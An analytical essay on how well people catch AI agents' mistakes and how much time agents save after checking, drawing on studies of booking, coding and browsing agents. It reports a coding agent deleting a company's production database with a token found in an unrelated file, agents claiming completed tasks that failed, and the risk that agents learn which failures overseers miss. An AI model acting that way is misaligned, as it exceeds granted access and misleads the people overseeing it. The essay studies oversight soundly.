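American Airlines uses software called AURA to predict who will miss a connection and move them to another flight in advance. It works for the airline rather than the passenger, and it began in 2023, before most of today's agents existed. Elliott (2026), in *Since when does an airline change your itinerary without asking?*, describes two complaints from August 2026, by the newspaper columnist Marc Thiessen and the media consultant Beverly Hallberg. Both were on late flights, but their connections were late too. Hallberg got her original booking back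 by phoning the airline while her plane waited on the tarmac.

Mistakes like these are easy to notice and fairly easy to reverse if the old seat is still free. The passenger has to call the airline, which can mean an afternoon on hold. American says the technology has cut the average delay in reaching a final destination by 25% since 2023. That could well make up for many needless rebookings, but the airline's figure doesn't show how many there are.

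On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database and backups of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. The company's founder, Jeremy Crane, had given the agent, which was running Claude Opus 4.6, a routine job in a test environment. *How to manage AI agents without wrecking your business* (Aquino, 2026) reports that the agent ran into a problem with its login credentials and decided to fix it by deleting a storage volume. It found an access token in an unrelated file. The token also worked on the company's live systems, and the system did not require confirmation before the deletion.

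Crane was watching when the agent deleted the data, but the deletion took only nine seconds, so he had no time to stop it. He also had no quick way to undo it. PocketOS's customers lost reservation records and new sign-ups, and 30 hours later he was still working to restore service. An approval step before the deletion would have given him a chance to refuse it.

### The number companies don't publish

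Companies that run booking and shopping agents don't appear to publish the share of their completed transactions that contain mistakes. Travellers and travel agencies would need that figure, broken down by type of purchase, to decide which bookings to check.

The companies that provide these agents must have some data on their mistakes. If an agent asks for approval, its provider can count how often users refuse or correct what it proposes. It can also count complaints, disputed charges and bookings that users cancel within an hour. These counts would exclude errors that nobody noticed, and a user who cancels may have changed plans. A provider would also need a large sample of bookings to show that errors are rare enough to make checks unnecessary.

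Im had a language model read the agent's conversations and mark each one as a pass or a fail. The model passed 92% of the runs that had failed the benchmark's own scoring. Im and a second person independently labelled a sample of 120 runs and, after settling their disagreements, confirmed 11 forbidden changes. The model had passed all 11, and a stronger model passed six. When Im also gave the stronger model the policy document, it caught all 11 but failed most of the runs that were correct.

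Eleven cases is a small sample, but the reason for the misses is plausible. In Im's main example, the agent cancels a reservation it should have left alone, and the conversation ends politely. A company that measured errors from such conversations could report a very low error rate in good faith.

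## How many of an agent's mistakes a human checker catches

An agent that gets one hotel booking in fifty wrong makes 20 mistakes in 1,000 bookings. If a travel agency's employee checks every booking and catches 12 of the mistakes, eight customers still get the wrong booking, and if she catches only two, 18 do. The agency can't tell how many mistakes she catches if it only counts her approvals.

### Two kinds of error

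A checker can miss a wrong action and let it through, or raise a false alarm and stop a sound one. The catch rate, s, is one minus the miss rate. Overall accuracy is a poor substitute, because an employee who approves all 1,000 bookings without reading them is right 98% of the time but catches none of the 20 errors.

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, measured how often people who don't work in software allow actions they should block and block actions they should allow. One group of 34 approved or refused each of 18 actions by an assistant during a simulated day of email, errands and a trip to the airport. Eleven of the actions were part of what the user had asked for, and seven, such as buying a $25 lounge pass, went beyond it. The group blocked 59.6% of the actions that went beyond the request and allowed 94.1% of the others,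 taking an average of about eight seconds per action.

At those rates, the employee would catch 12 of the 20 wrong bookings and stop 58 of the 980 sound ones. Five out of six of her refusals would be false alarms, which waste time and sometimes lose a room to another guest. Real bookings may well differ from the simulation, where nobody's money was at stake and more than a third of the actions went beyond the request, far more than a decent agent would attempt. Some of these actions were also fairly harmless. For example, 30 of the 34 people let the assistant phone the airport to confirm the flight. Excluding that action, the group blocked 68% of the actions that went beyond the request.

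A stricter checker misses fewer dangerous actions but raises more false alarms. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an automated checker that screens the actions of the company's coding agent. Its strict first stage missed 6.6% of a small set of real dangerous actions and flagged 8.5% of ordinary ones. Adding a second stage, which rechecked the flagged actions, cut false alarms to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%. A person checking in a hurry probably also raises fewer false alarms and misses more dangerous actions, without meaning to.

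### Three studies of a browsing agent

Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, studied how the display affects the mistakes people catch. They used Magentic-UI, a research agent that operates a web browser and lists its steps next to screenshots. Each of their three studies had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company who already knew about agents.

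The first study looked at how people check the agent's work with the existing display. Participants ran three tasks at once: adding a Hawaiian pizza to a restaurant's online cart, saving all the tuna appetisers from a recipe site to a file, and working out what a family of four would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. They could edit the agent's plan or take over the browser, but the result was still wrong in one of nine completed pizza attempts, five of ten recipe attempts and ten of twelve aquarium attempts.

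In the failed pizza order, the participant had also asked for garlic puffs and fries. The agent logged that it had added three items, and the participant believed this, but the cart held only two. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three of the six participants noticed, but none of those three got the right answer. Several people found the log so long and repetitive that they struggled to follow it again after looking away.

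The second study tried three shorter summaries, which the researchers drew up by hand:

- The *flowchart* showed the agent's main steps in order.
- The *citation* display explained the answer in a short text with links to screenshots.
- The *specification* listed what a correct answer required, with a tick for each requirement the agent had met, and then the assumptions it had made, such as that the family would bring no guests.

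Participants judged finished answers to research questions, two wrong and one correct for each display. They recognised 39% of the wrong answers with the flowchart, 52% with the citations and 65% with the specification. They recognised all the correct answers with the specification, 92% with the flowchart and 83% with the citations. Judging an answer took almost nine minutes with the specification and six and a half with each of the other displays. Each display came with its own questions, which may explain some of the difference.

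In the third study, the researchers combined the specification with the full log and linked each requirement to its evidence. Twelve new participants each judged eight answers, half of them wrong, using the original display for four and the new one for the other four. They had about five minutes per answer and could use the web freely.

| | Original display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Answers judged correctly | 73% | 77% |
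| Average time per answer | 233 seconds | 221 seconds |
| Average time when they found an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence, from 1 to 7 | 4.2 | 4.6 |
| Average confidence when they missed an error | 3.6 | 4.8 |

People found errors faster with the new display, but they didn't find more of them. The published averages imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers, or 54%, with either display. Accuracy rose slightly only because they rejected two correct answers with the original display and none with the new one. People who missed an error were also much more confident with the new display that there wasn't one. With so few participants, the gain in speed could be due to chance, and the rise in false confidence is only just large enough to rule chance out.

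Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the green ticks misled checkers. They had based the ticks on the agent's own account of its work, so a requirement got a tick even when the agent had wrongly recorded it as met.

### Plenty of checking, few catches

Low effort is not the main reason people miss errors. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people programming tasks to do with a coding agent. In some tasks they had planted a defect that the automatic tests didn't detect. Participants fixed 28 of 71 such defects, or 39%. In 79% of the cases where they didn't fix the defect, they rated their confidence in the finished code at four or five out of five.

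Participants had done some checking beyond the compulsory tests in 65 of the 71 cases, but they often reran an example that couldn't expose the defect or asked the agent to check its own code. In one task, the agent's code ignored refunds when it added up a customer's charges. To find the defect, participants had to read the code or try a charge with a refund. In five cases, participants produced output that exposed the defect but didn't see what it meant.

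A traveller who carefully compares the dates and price of the Florida hotel with her request is in the same position, because both are correct.

### Why better agents are harder to check

The catch rate also depends on the agent. As an agent improves, its remaining errors tend to become harder to catch, for several reasons.

People overlook rare things more often than common ones. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes the classic experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which participants searched images for a target. When the share of images containing a target fell from 50% to 1%, the share of targets they missed rose from 7% to 30%. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites studies that found the same effect in trained radiologists and airport security staff, and calls it stubborn.

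*Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) analyses an experiment in which students sorted images of white blood cells into cancerous and healthy. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, the students missed 51.1% of the cancerous ones, even though they knew the proportion. False alarms fell as misses rose, so the students had probably become more inclined to answer "healthy" rather than worse at telling the cells apart.

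A second reviewer is not always the solution. If each of three people is right with probability p, independently of the others, their majority is right with probability

p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

which is less than p whenever p is below one half. In the 10% condition, majority votes did miss more cancerous cells than individuals. A travel agency could let any single reviewer stop a booking instead, but then it would get every reviewer's false alarms.

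A more accurate agent can still reduce the number of errors that reach customers, even if the checker catches a smaller share of them. If an agent improves from one wrong room booking in ten to one in fifty, and the employee's catch rate drops from 60% to 30% as a result, the number of wrong bookings that reach customers falls from 40 to 14 per 1,000. But her checking takes as long as before and now prevents six errors per 1,000 bookings instead of 60.

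Repetition also makes people less attentive. Anthropic first reported that Claude Code users accepted 93% of its permission requests, and by August 2026 the figure was 97%, according to its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Nearly all the requests may be sound, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people have stopped reading them. The company therefore also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, in which it replaced the text of one request partway through each coding session with a plainly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

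Anthropic published these figures to explain why it was replacing most permission requests with an automated check, so it stood to benefit if people did poorly. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose from a mistake. Approval fatigue can explain only part of the result, because five out of six testers missed the command even when they had seen few requests.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents that work with files. In 80 of them, users had set the agent to run everything without asking for approval, because otherwise they would have had to answer hundreds of requests in a session. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners said that they click through familiar requests and sometimes skip the review when they are short of time.

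A fluent account of the work encourages automation bias. In the second Magentic-UI study, people who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process looked reasonable. The flowchart, which emphasized the process most, had the lowest catch rate. Agents also rarely report failure. *CURA* (2026) studied an agent that fully solves four out of five desktop tasks. In 64 of its 71 failed runs, the agent ended by reporting that it had completed the task. As such an agent improves, more of its reports of success are true, so users have more reason to believe all of them, including the false ones.

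Obvious failures make people look harder for a while. When one of Dissanayake and colleagues' hidden defects came straight after a task in which the agent had visibly failed, participants fixed 12 of 24. When the agent completed one sound task in between, participants in that group fixed 1 of 11. That group had only six people, so the size of the drop is uncertain. But an agent that seldom fails visibly will seldom prompt its user to check more closely in this way.

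Knowledge of the task matters too. In the same study, beginners fixed 17% of the hidden defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. People who often handed work to agents did no better than those who rarely did. If using agents also reduces people's knowledge of the task, their catch rates should fall further over time.

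### Do agents weaken the people who oversee them?

Mitchell and colleagues argue that overseeing an agent makes people worse at catching its mistakes. They write, "Oversight degrades the overseer." To spot a mistake, a person needs to pay attention, understand accurately what the agent is doing, and know the task. People maintain these abilities largely by doing the task themselves. Once an agent takes over and people only watch and approve, experienced users get less practice and new ones may never learn. Mitchell and colleagues cite research on people who use automation heavily, including findings of lost skills and weaker critical thinking.

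They also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers often train and evaluate agents on signals from users, such as approval rates. If a tired user's approval counts as evidence that a plan was good, training may favour confident, easily skimmed summaries, which make the next user less careful. An agent could even learn which failures its overseers tend to miss. The loop is plausible, but Mitchell and colleagues present it as a risk and don't document a case.

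Mitchell and colleagues argue that people will not adapt to agents as they did to search engines, because a search engine gives its user a page to evaluate, while an agent asks her to authorise one step of a plan already under way. They add that agents are changing too quickly for people to catch up. They also argue that better explanations would help but not solve the problem, because explanations can also make people trust a system too much. The third Magentic-UI study supports this point, since its better display raised confidence but did not change the catch rate.

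The argument is more convincing about attention than about skill. Anthropic's testers got worse within a single session, whereas much of the evidence on lost skill comes from other activities, such as writing essays with a chatbot. How much skill matters also depends on the task. A traveller whose agent books her trips will still know that Florida isn't in Italy, but a travel agency employee who no longer puts together complicated itineraries may gradually stop noticing that a connection is too short.

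Mitchell and colleagues recommend that organisations give reviewers breaks, rotate them between tasks, have them practise regularly without AI, and plant errors to check whether they are still paying attention. Epping and colleagues tested a related idea on a platform where people label medical images. Cancerous cells appeared in 20% of the images that needed labels. When the researchers raised the share of cancerous cells from 20% to 50% in a separate set of images that came with feedback, people missed fewer cancerous cells. A travel agency could mix fake bookings with known errors into its employee's queue and tell her when she misses one. She would spend some time on the fake bookings and probably raise more false alarms about real ones.

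### When people check more carefully

Claude Code's users approve almost every individual action, but they reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes. Many of these rejections may reflect a change of mind rather than an error in the plan. Users may also be more willing to reject plans because they see fewer of them and can tell what each would lead to.

People also pay more attention when they can see what is at stake. In Yan's experiment, 21% of the group that approved every action let the assistant announce publicly that the user was travelling, while 35% let it buy $12 of travel insurance. A participant in Dissanayake and colleagues' study said the programming tasks had felt unimportant and that they would have checked a serious one more. Experiments on visual search partly support this. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that people detected rare targets better when some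 targets earned a larger reward than others, but a target's rarity affected performance more than its reward did.

Feedback seems to help as well. Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants how their first three solutions had done before giving them three more tasks. The share of hidden defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51%. They made extra checks about as often as before, but aimed them better and were more likely to recognise a defect when they saw one. Their confidence was no more reliable than before. Practice may explain some of the improvement.

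People in Yan's study didn't seem to check more carefully when they were asked less often. Another group first set general rules for the assistant, and so had to decide on about 11 actions instead of 18. When the assistant asked them about an action that went beyond the request, they approved it 67% of the time, compared with 40% in the group that decided on every action. The comparison isn't quite fair, because people who had banned a type of action were never asked about it.

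### What to show before a hotel booking

For the Naples hotel, a good approval screen would show:

- the city and country: Naples, Florida, USA;
- the dates and the number of nights;
- the names of the travellers;
- the total price, including taxes and fees;
- the cancellation terms: nonrefundable;
- any departure from the request, and any guess: "You didn't say which Naples. Your flight goes to Rome, Italy."

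Morgan Lewis' list for nonrefundable bookings also includes most of these details. They describe what the traveller will get, which she can compare with what she wanted. Many approval screens instead describe what the software is about to do. In 31 of the 290 reports in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, the agent showed its user a command without explaining how the command would affect the files. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that a permission request should also make clear whether the user can recover from the action, which for a hotel booking means stating the cancellation terms.

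The last line on the screen matters most here because the other details could all be accurate and still describe the wrong trip. It resembles the list of assumptions in the specification display, which participants praised and two used to find errors. But software has to work out what to put in that line, and the concierge can't report choosing between two towns called Naples if it never detected that there were two. Separately comparing the hotel's country with the flight's destination would catch the problem without relying on the concierge's report.

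The city, dates and price should likewise come from the hotel's own booking record. The participant with the garlic puffs trusted the agent's log and should have checked the cart instead. It also seems wise to leave out green ticks and messages such as "All details verified", given what happened in the third Magentic-UI study.

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes approval steps that let the user edit an action as well as approve or reject it. Some Magentic-UI participants asked for an option like this. A traveller who sees "Florida" could then change the destination without starting again. When the agent has had to guess, the screen could replace "Approve" with two buttons, "Naples, Italy" and "Naples, Florida". Mitchell and colleagues recommend offering alternatives instead of a single suggestion, and users are much less likely to tap out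 of habit when there is no default to accept. They also cite evidence that people tend to dislike designs that make them think harder, so it makes sense for a provider to ask only when the request is really ambiguous.

The evidence for this screen comes from code, files and research questions, but a hotel confirmation is shorter and more familiar than those. Travellers may catch more than 54% of errors on a clear screen, or fewer after forty good bookings in a row. A provider could measure this by running simulated trips with volunteers, planting a wrong booking in some of them, and counting how many of the wrong bookings the volunteers refuse.

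## How much of the time saved is left after checking

Suppose the Naples traveller would need 45 minutes to find and book a hotel by hand. With the concierge, the traveller spends three minutes explaining the request, waits ten minutes, and spends two minutes comparing the proposed booking with the request and the flight. The total is 15 minutes, a third of the time needed by hand. An agent that never made a mistake wouldn't reduce the total, because the traveller would still have to explain, wait and check.

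### A ceiling on the speedup

Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, a paper on measuring the time AI saves, puts this in general terms. Say a task takes H minutes by hand. With an agent, a person spends P minutes on instructions, L minutes waiting and v minutes checking. However good the agent is, the speedup can't exceed

H / (P + L + v)

Lijo compares this to Amdahl's law in computing, which says that the part of a job a faster machine can't speed up limits the speedup of the whole. For the 45-minute booking, the ceiling depends heavily on the check:

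| | Instructing | Waiting | Checking | Total minutes | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-minute check | 3 | 10 | 2 | 15 | 3.0 |
| Same check, instant agent | 3 | 0 | 2 | 5 | 9.0 |
| Every detail checked on the hotel's website | 3 | 10 | 10 | 23 | 2.0 |
| Check as long as the task | 3 | 10 | 45 | 58 | 0.8 |

The last row is plausible. The traveller can check in seconds whether a hotel is in Italy. But to check that it is the cheapest quiet hotel by the sea, they would have to search again, and would lose 13 minutes overall by using the agent. Most people would trust the agent about the price. How much time an agent saves therefore depends partly on what its user is willing to leave unchecked.

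Repairs add surprisingly little to these totals. If the agent gets one booking in fifty wrong, the traveller catches 60% of the errors, and each takes 15 minutes to put right, repairs add an average of 11 seconds per booking. A perfect agent would save those 11 seconds. To save more, the traveller would have to check faster or less often. (None of this counts the harm from errors the traveller misses, which helps decide whether a check is worth its minutes.)

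### From 100 times faster to 1.12

In September 2025, OpenAI announced GDPval, a test of AI models on tasks drawn from real work in 44 occupations. It said leading models could complete these tasks roughly 100 times faster and 100 times cheaper than industry experts. The speed figure compares the time a model takes to produce a draft with the time an expert takes to do the job. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind the test, also estimates the speedup when an expert reviews the draft and redoes the work if it isn't good enough.

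On 220 of the tasks, experts reported needing 404 minutes on average, nearly seven hours. GPT-5 produced a draft in about four and a half minutes, 90 times faster, but reviewing a draft took an expert 109 minutes. Graders who saw the work without labels preferred GPT-5's version to a human expert's 39% of the time. If the expert accepts those drafts and does the other 61% of tasks from scratch, the average time per task is

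4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 ≈ 360 minutes

An expert using the model is only 1.12 times faster than one working without it. If the expert keeps asking for new drafts until one is good enough, the speedup rises to 1.39 times.

Experts would have lost time with weaker models. GPT-4o's drafts won only 12.5% of the comparisons, so an expert who tried it once on each task would have worked at 0.87 times the normal speed. Drafting with GPT-5 and reviewing the result takes about 28% as long as doing the task unaided, so a model that drafts at that speed saves time only if more than about 28% of its drafts are acceptable.

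The figure of 1.12 is probably too low even for GPT-5, since a draft can be worse than an expert's version and still be usable. When other experts reviewed a sample of GPT-5's losing drafts, about 29% of their ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic". If only that share of losing drafts needed redoing, the speedup would be about 2.2. Lijo lets the repair of a failed draft take anything from no time to the full 404 minutes, which puts the speedup between 1.12 and a ceiling of 3.56, or 404 / (4.5 + 109).

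The review time is uncertain too. Patwardhan and colleagues timed graders who were seeing each task for the first time, and someone who reviews similar work every day might be quicker. They also left out the review that a human expert's own work would often get, which makes the model look worse. But their calculation assumes that reviewers recognise every unacceptable draft, and it ignores the harm from catastrophic mistakes.

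GPT-5 came out in 2025, and current models do much better work. If experts could accept 80% of the drafts, the same formula would give a speedup of 2.1, and at 95% it would give 3.0. Even if they could accept every draft, the speedup would be limited to 3.56 unless drafting or review also got faster. Instant drafts would raise that limit only to 3.7.

### What the clock showed for programmers

GDPval's speedups are calculated, but some of the best evidence from measured times with and without AI comes from programmers. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial run for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Sixteen developers completed 246 tasks on software projects they knew well, and each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. The developers took 19% longer when AI was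 allowed (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%). They had expected beforehand that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%.

Screen recordings showed that the developers spent about 9% of their time on AI-allowed tasks reviewing and cleaning up the AI's output, and another 4% waiting for it. They also had to write prompts, and they accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. They had worked on their projects for five years on average, so they were quick without help, which left the AI less time to save. An agent would likewise have less time to save for a traveller who books the same hotel in Naples every spring.

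Lijo reanalysed the data and found that the slowdown is 19% or 24%, depending on how the average treats long tasks. Nobody did the same task both with and without AI, so the trial can't show which tasks AI sped up. The data are consistent with AI having sped up anywhere from 3% to 82% of them.

The tools in that trial date from early 2025, so its result is now mainly of historical interest. METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten developers who returned from the earlier trial took 18% less time with AI (confidence interval: 38% less to 9% more). The 47 new developers took 4% less (confidence interval: 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include no change, so either result could be due to chance.

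METR considers the new figures unreliable and thinks AI probably saved more time than they suggest. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, and between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and twenty without. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably added to the problem. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a participant in the earlier trial also describes holding back important or daunting tasks to avoid having to do them without AI.

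The time saved after checking will only get harder to measure, because the more time people think an agent saves them, the less willing they are to work without it for a comparison.

### Minutes that move to someone else

Lijo's title refers to Frank Gilbreth, an efficiency engineer who tried shaving with two razors at once. He saved 44 seconds but then lost two minutes bandaging his throat.

When people use AI, the person who saves time by skipping a check may not be the one harmed by the errors. Lijo imagines two analysts who each get an AI draft of a one-page brief that would take 90 minutes to write by hand. One checks the draft against company filings, corrects two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The other likes the draft and hands it in unchecked after six minutes. The second analyst has saved 28 minutes more, but somebody will have to find the two wrong figures later or make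 a decision based on them.

Something similar happened in an experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, which Lijo reanalyses. They gave consultants a task they had chosen because GPT-4 handled it badly. Consultants without AI took 37.7 minutes on average and got the right answer 84.5% of the time. Those with GPT-4 and a short introduction to prompting took 26.2 minutes but were right only 60% of the time. They saved 11.5 minutes per task and made 24.5 more mistakes per hundred tasks, so the AI was worth using only if a wrong answer cost less than

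11.5 / 0.245 ≈ 47 minutes

to deal with later. Few clients would get off so lightly. On tasks that suited the model, consultants with AI were 25% faster and also did better work.

Using an AI and checking its work can also be worthwhile when it saves no time overall. Lijo cites a trial in which physicians with GPT-4 spent about two minutes longer on each case than those without it, but scored 6.5% higher for their reasoning.

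In software, much of the work that AI shifts to other people goes to the colleagues who review new code. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on programming with AI, cites data from Faros AI, a company that tracks the work of 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams. By May 2026, individual developers were still more productive with AI, but review time, bugs per developer and incidents per code change had all grown several times faster than those gains. In METR's 2025 trial, according to Lijo, developers spent 14.9 minutes per task on fixes after a colleague's review when AI was allowed and 9.7 minutes when it was not, though that difference could be due to chance.

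The Faros figures don't prove that teams lost time overall. If a team used to spend 100 hours a week writing code and 10 reviewing it, doubling the review time adds 10 hours, while a 20% gain in writing saves about 20. Nobody assigned AI to these teams at random, so other changes may also have contributed. Some teams can shorten reviews by running automated tests instead of reading every line.

A travel agency could easily miss work shifting from one employee to another. If an employee approves her AI agent's hotel bookings without reading them, she will clear her queue early, but a colleague on the complaints desk will spend the afternoon on the phone about the bookings that were wrong. The agency may record the colleague's extra hours as a customer service problem.

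### What people say they save

Surveys cover far more people than trials do, but they rely on people's own estimates, and the developers in METR's study misjudged the effect of AI on their own work by about 40 percentage points.

The most detailed figures on checking come from a survey of 637 scientists in the US and the UK, which Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) report in *AI in Science*. The survey was part of a joint project by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech. Scientists who said AI saved them time estimated that it saved just under seven hours a week on average. Codreanu told Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, that 89% of these scientists spend more than a tenth of the time they save on checking AI output, and 46% spend more than a quarter.

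A scientist who saves seven hours and spends a quarter of that time on checking keeps a little over five. The seven hours may already exclude checking time, because Campus Technology's *AI's Productivity Gains in Science Tempered by Time Spent Validating Outputs* (2026) describes them as a net saving. In either case, more than half of the scientists surveyed keep at least three-quarters of the time they save. However, Google sells AI, and the survey recruited scientists through online panels, where frequent AI users may be overrepresented.

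How long checking takes depends on the field. Hall points out that a mathematical proof can be checked using formal rules, but to check a prediction about what a protein does, somebody has to make the protein in a laboratory and test it in a living system. In the survey, 41% of the scientists said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown. For them, longer waits for laboratory testing have offset part of the time saved on coming up with ideas.

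*Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026), a study from OpenAI, used logs instead of people's estimates, covering more than half a million messages that 1,819 scientists sent to ChatGPT. The scientists asked it to clarify, check or revise its answer after about a third of their requests, and did so more often when the request needed more expertise. The study counts requests, not minutes, and misses any checking outside ChatGPT, such as opening a cited paper to see whether it supports the claim.

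Across the wider workforce, savings are very uneven. Lazer, Uslu and colleagues surveyed 20,275 American workers in the summer of 2026 for *AI and Time at Work* (2026). A third said that AI saved them at least an hour a week, but the 9% who reported saving eight hours or more accounted for over half of the hours saved. Where almost everyone used AI, 66% of workers said their employer had come to expect more work from them, compared with 25% where only a few people did. Workers under that pressure may well use the time they save to produce more instead of checking what they have.

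Gains in speed also overstate what the saved time is worth. In METR's early 2026 survey of 349 technical workers (METR, 2026), the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but the median estimate of how much more valuable the work had become was only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on how METR asked the question. One likely reason is that people use AI for things they wouldn't otherwise have bothered to do. An agent can plan ten weekends in Naples in the time a traveller needs to plan one, but someone going once needs only one plan. METR's own staff, who knew about the 2025 trial, reported smaller gains in value than any other group in the survey.

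### Waiting for someone to say yes

The ceiling formula counts the agent's working time as the traveller's own, but people usually do something else while they wait. Some developers in METR's second trial found it hard to report how long a task had taken because they had worked on another one while the agent ran. If the traveller answers emails during the agent's ten minutes, the booking takes only five minutes of their own time, a ninth of what it would take by hand.

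The booking can still take much longer to complete. Say the traveller gives the instructions at 10:00 and goes into a meeting. The agent asks for approval at 10:13. The traveller sees the request at 11:58, checks it and approves it at noon. By hand, they would have finished at 10:45. The agent has saved them 40 minutes of work but delayed the booking by 75 minutes.

For a hotel room in a quiet month, the delay hardly matters. But if the fare for a cheap flight rises by $80 before the traveller approves it, the approval step has cost $80 plus two minutes of the traveller's labour, worth $1 at $30 an hour. A study that measured only the labour would leave out the $80. A standing instruction to buy at or below a certain fare would avoid the delay, but then nobody would check the flight before the agent paid.

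Amir Balaish argues in PhocusWire, a travel-industry publication, that the delays get much worse when a few employees have to approve bookings for thousands of customers. Balaish is chief executive of Wenrix, which sells software for automating ticket changes and refunds, and so has a commercial interest in removing human checks. Balaish says software can work out thousands of changes almost at once after a major disruption, but an agency that requires a person to validate each one can carry them out only as fast as its staff can read.

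Rough arithmetic supports Balaish. If a storm disrupts the trips of 3,000 passengers and ten employees spend two minutes on each case, the last passenger waits ten hours. The seat the software found for that passenger will probably be gone by then. Balaish reports that one large online travel agency now handles more than 93% of its cases automatically, with 99.8% accuracy. At those rates, the ten employees would handle only 210 of the 3,000 cases, taking 42 minutes if these were no harder than the rest. About six of the automated cases would be wrong.

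Balaish doesn't name the agency or explain how it measured accuracy, so the six errors may leave out rebookings that passengers didn't want. Software can get a refund right without asking anyone because the fare rules set the correct amount. But a new flight can follow every rule and still be wrong for the passenger, who might have preferred a direct flight tomorrow to a connection through Frankfurt tonight. Balaish accepts that people are still needed when a traveller's intent is unclear. Wenrix guarantees its customers against agency debit memos, the bills airlines send agencies for mistakes such as wrong refunds, if its software causes them. The guarantee doesn't cover a passenger put on the wrong flight.

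The queue also exists only because ten people are checking for all the passengers. If the agency sends each passenger the proposed flight and asks for approval, 3,000 people can check at the same time, and each of them knows better than any employee whether Frankfurt suits them. Many would answer within minutes. Others will be asleep, in the air or without a charged phone, and for them the agency has to choose between booking a flight they may not want and risking the loss of the seat.

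## The error rate at which checking starts to pay

A two-minute check of a hotel booking is worth making only if it saves more than two minutes on average. The average saving depends on the error rate q, the catch rate s and how much time each catch saves. A catch saves less than c, the time lost to a missed error, because the traveller still has to spend time R correcting the booking.

### A check of fixed length

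If nobody checks, errors cost an average of qc minutes per booking. A traveller who checks every booking spends v minutes each time, repairs a share qs of the bookings at R minutes each, and misses a share q(1 − s) that cost c minutes each. Checking is cheaper when

v + qsR + q(1 − s)c < qc

or, after rearranging,

qs(c − R) > v

The break-even error rate is therefore

v / (s(c − R))

This is the Hand formula for negligence, adjusted for the errors a check misses and the time it takes to repair those it finds. Checking, repairs and losses are all measured in minutes, so losses of money need converting. At $30 an hour, a $300 loss is 600 minutes.

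Say the check takes two minutes and catches 80% of errors, and a repair takes ten minutes. If the room is nonrefundable and a missed error costs 600 minutes, the break-even error rate is

2 / (0.8 × 590) ≈ 0.42%

or about one booking in 236. If the room is refundable and a missed error costs only 30 minutes, it is 2 / (0.8 × 20) = 12.5%, or one booking in eight.

An agent that gets 2% of bookings wrong falls between the two. For the nonrefundable room, the check prevents an average of 9.4 minutes of trouble, well over the two minutes it takes. For the refundable room it prevents about 20 seconds. The traveller should check the first booking and leave the second alone, although the same agent made both. (The $600 room in Florida costs at least 1,200 minutes at this rate, which puts its break-even error rate at about 0.21%.)

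A careless check needs a worse agent to justify it:

| Catch rate | Break-even if a miss costs 600 minutes | Break-even if a miss costs 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.42% | 12.5% |
| 50% | 0.68% | 20% |
| 20% | 1.7% | 50% |

People catch a smaller share of errors as errors become rarer. Suppose the agent's error rate falls from 2% to 1%, and the traveller's catch rate drops from 80% to 20% as their attention fades. Checking the nonrefundable room now prevents only 1.2 minutes of trouble on average, which is less time than the check takes. A clearer screen that brought the catch rate back to 80% would make the check worthwhile again.

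Few people know their agent's error rate or their own catch rate, but they need only the product, qs, which is how often a check finds an error. A two-minute check that saves 590 minutes whenever it finds an error is worth making if it finds at least one in 295 bookings. For the refundable room, it has to find one in every ten. A travel agency can count this. If an employee checked 3,000 nonrefundable bookings last year and corrected four, her checks took more time than they saved. The agency can't tell from this count whether the agent made few errors or she missed most of them.

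False alarms raise the break-even rate a little. In Yan's experiment, people stopped about 6% of the actions they should have allowed. If each false alarm takes five minutes to sort out, false alarms add about 18 seconds to the average check, and the break-even rate for the nonrefundable room rises from 0.42% to 0.49%. It would rise further if the room sometimes sold out during the delay.

When all bookings have the same costs and error rate, following the rule means checking either all of them or none. Factories have long used a similar rule to decide whether to inspect every part or none.

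### When to book by hand

A sufficiently bad agent isn't worth using even with a check. Booking by hand takes the traveller 45 minutes. Delegating takes three minutes of instructions and two of checking, plus the cost of errors. For the nonrefundable room, that comes to

3 + 2 + q(0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 600) = 5 + 128q

minutes, which is less than 45 as long as q is below about 31%. This leaves out the agent's working time, on the assumption that the traveller does something else meanwhile. It also assumes that the traveller never makes mistakes. If they got one booking in 100 wrong by hand, the limit would rise to about 36%.

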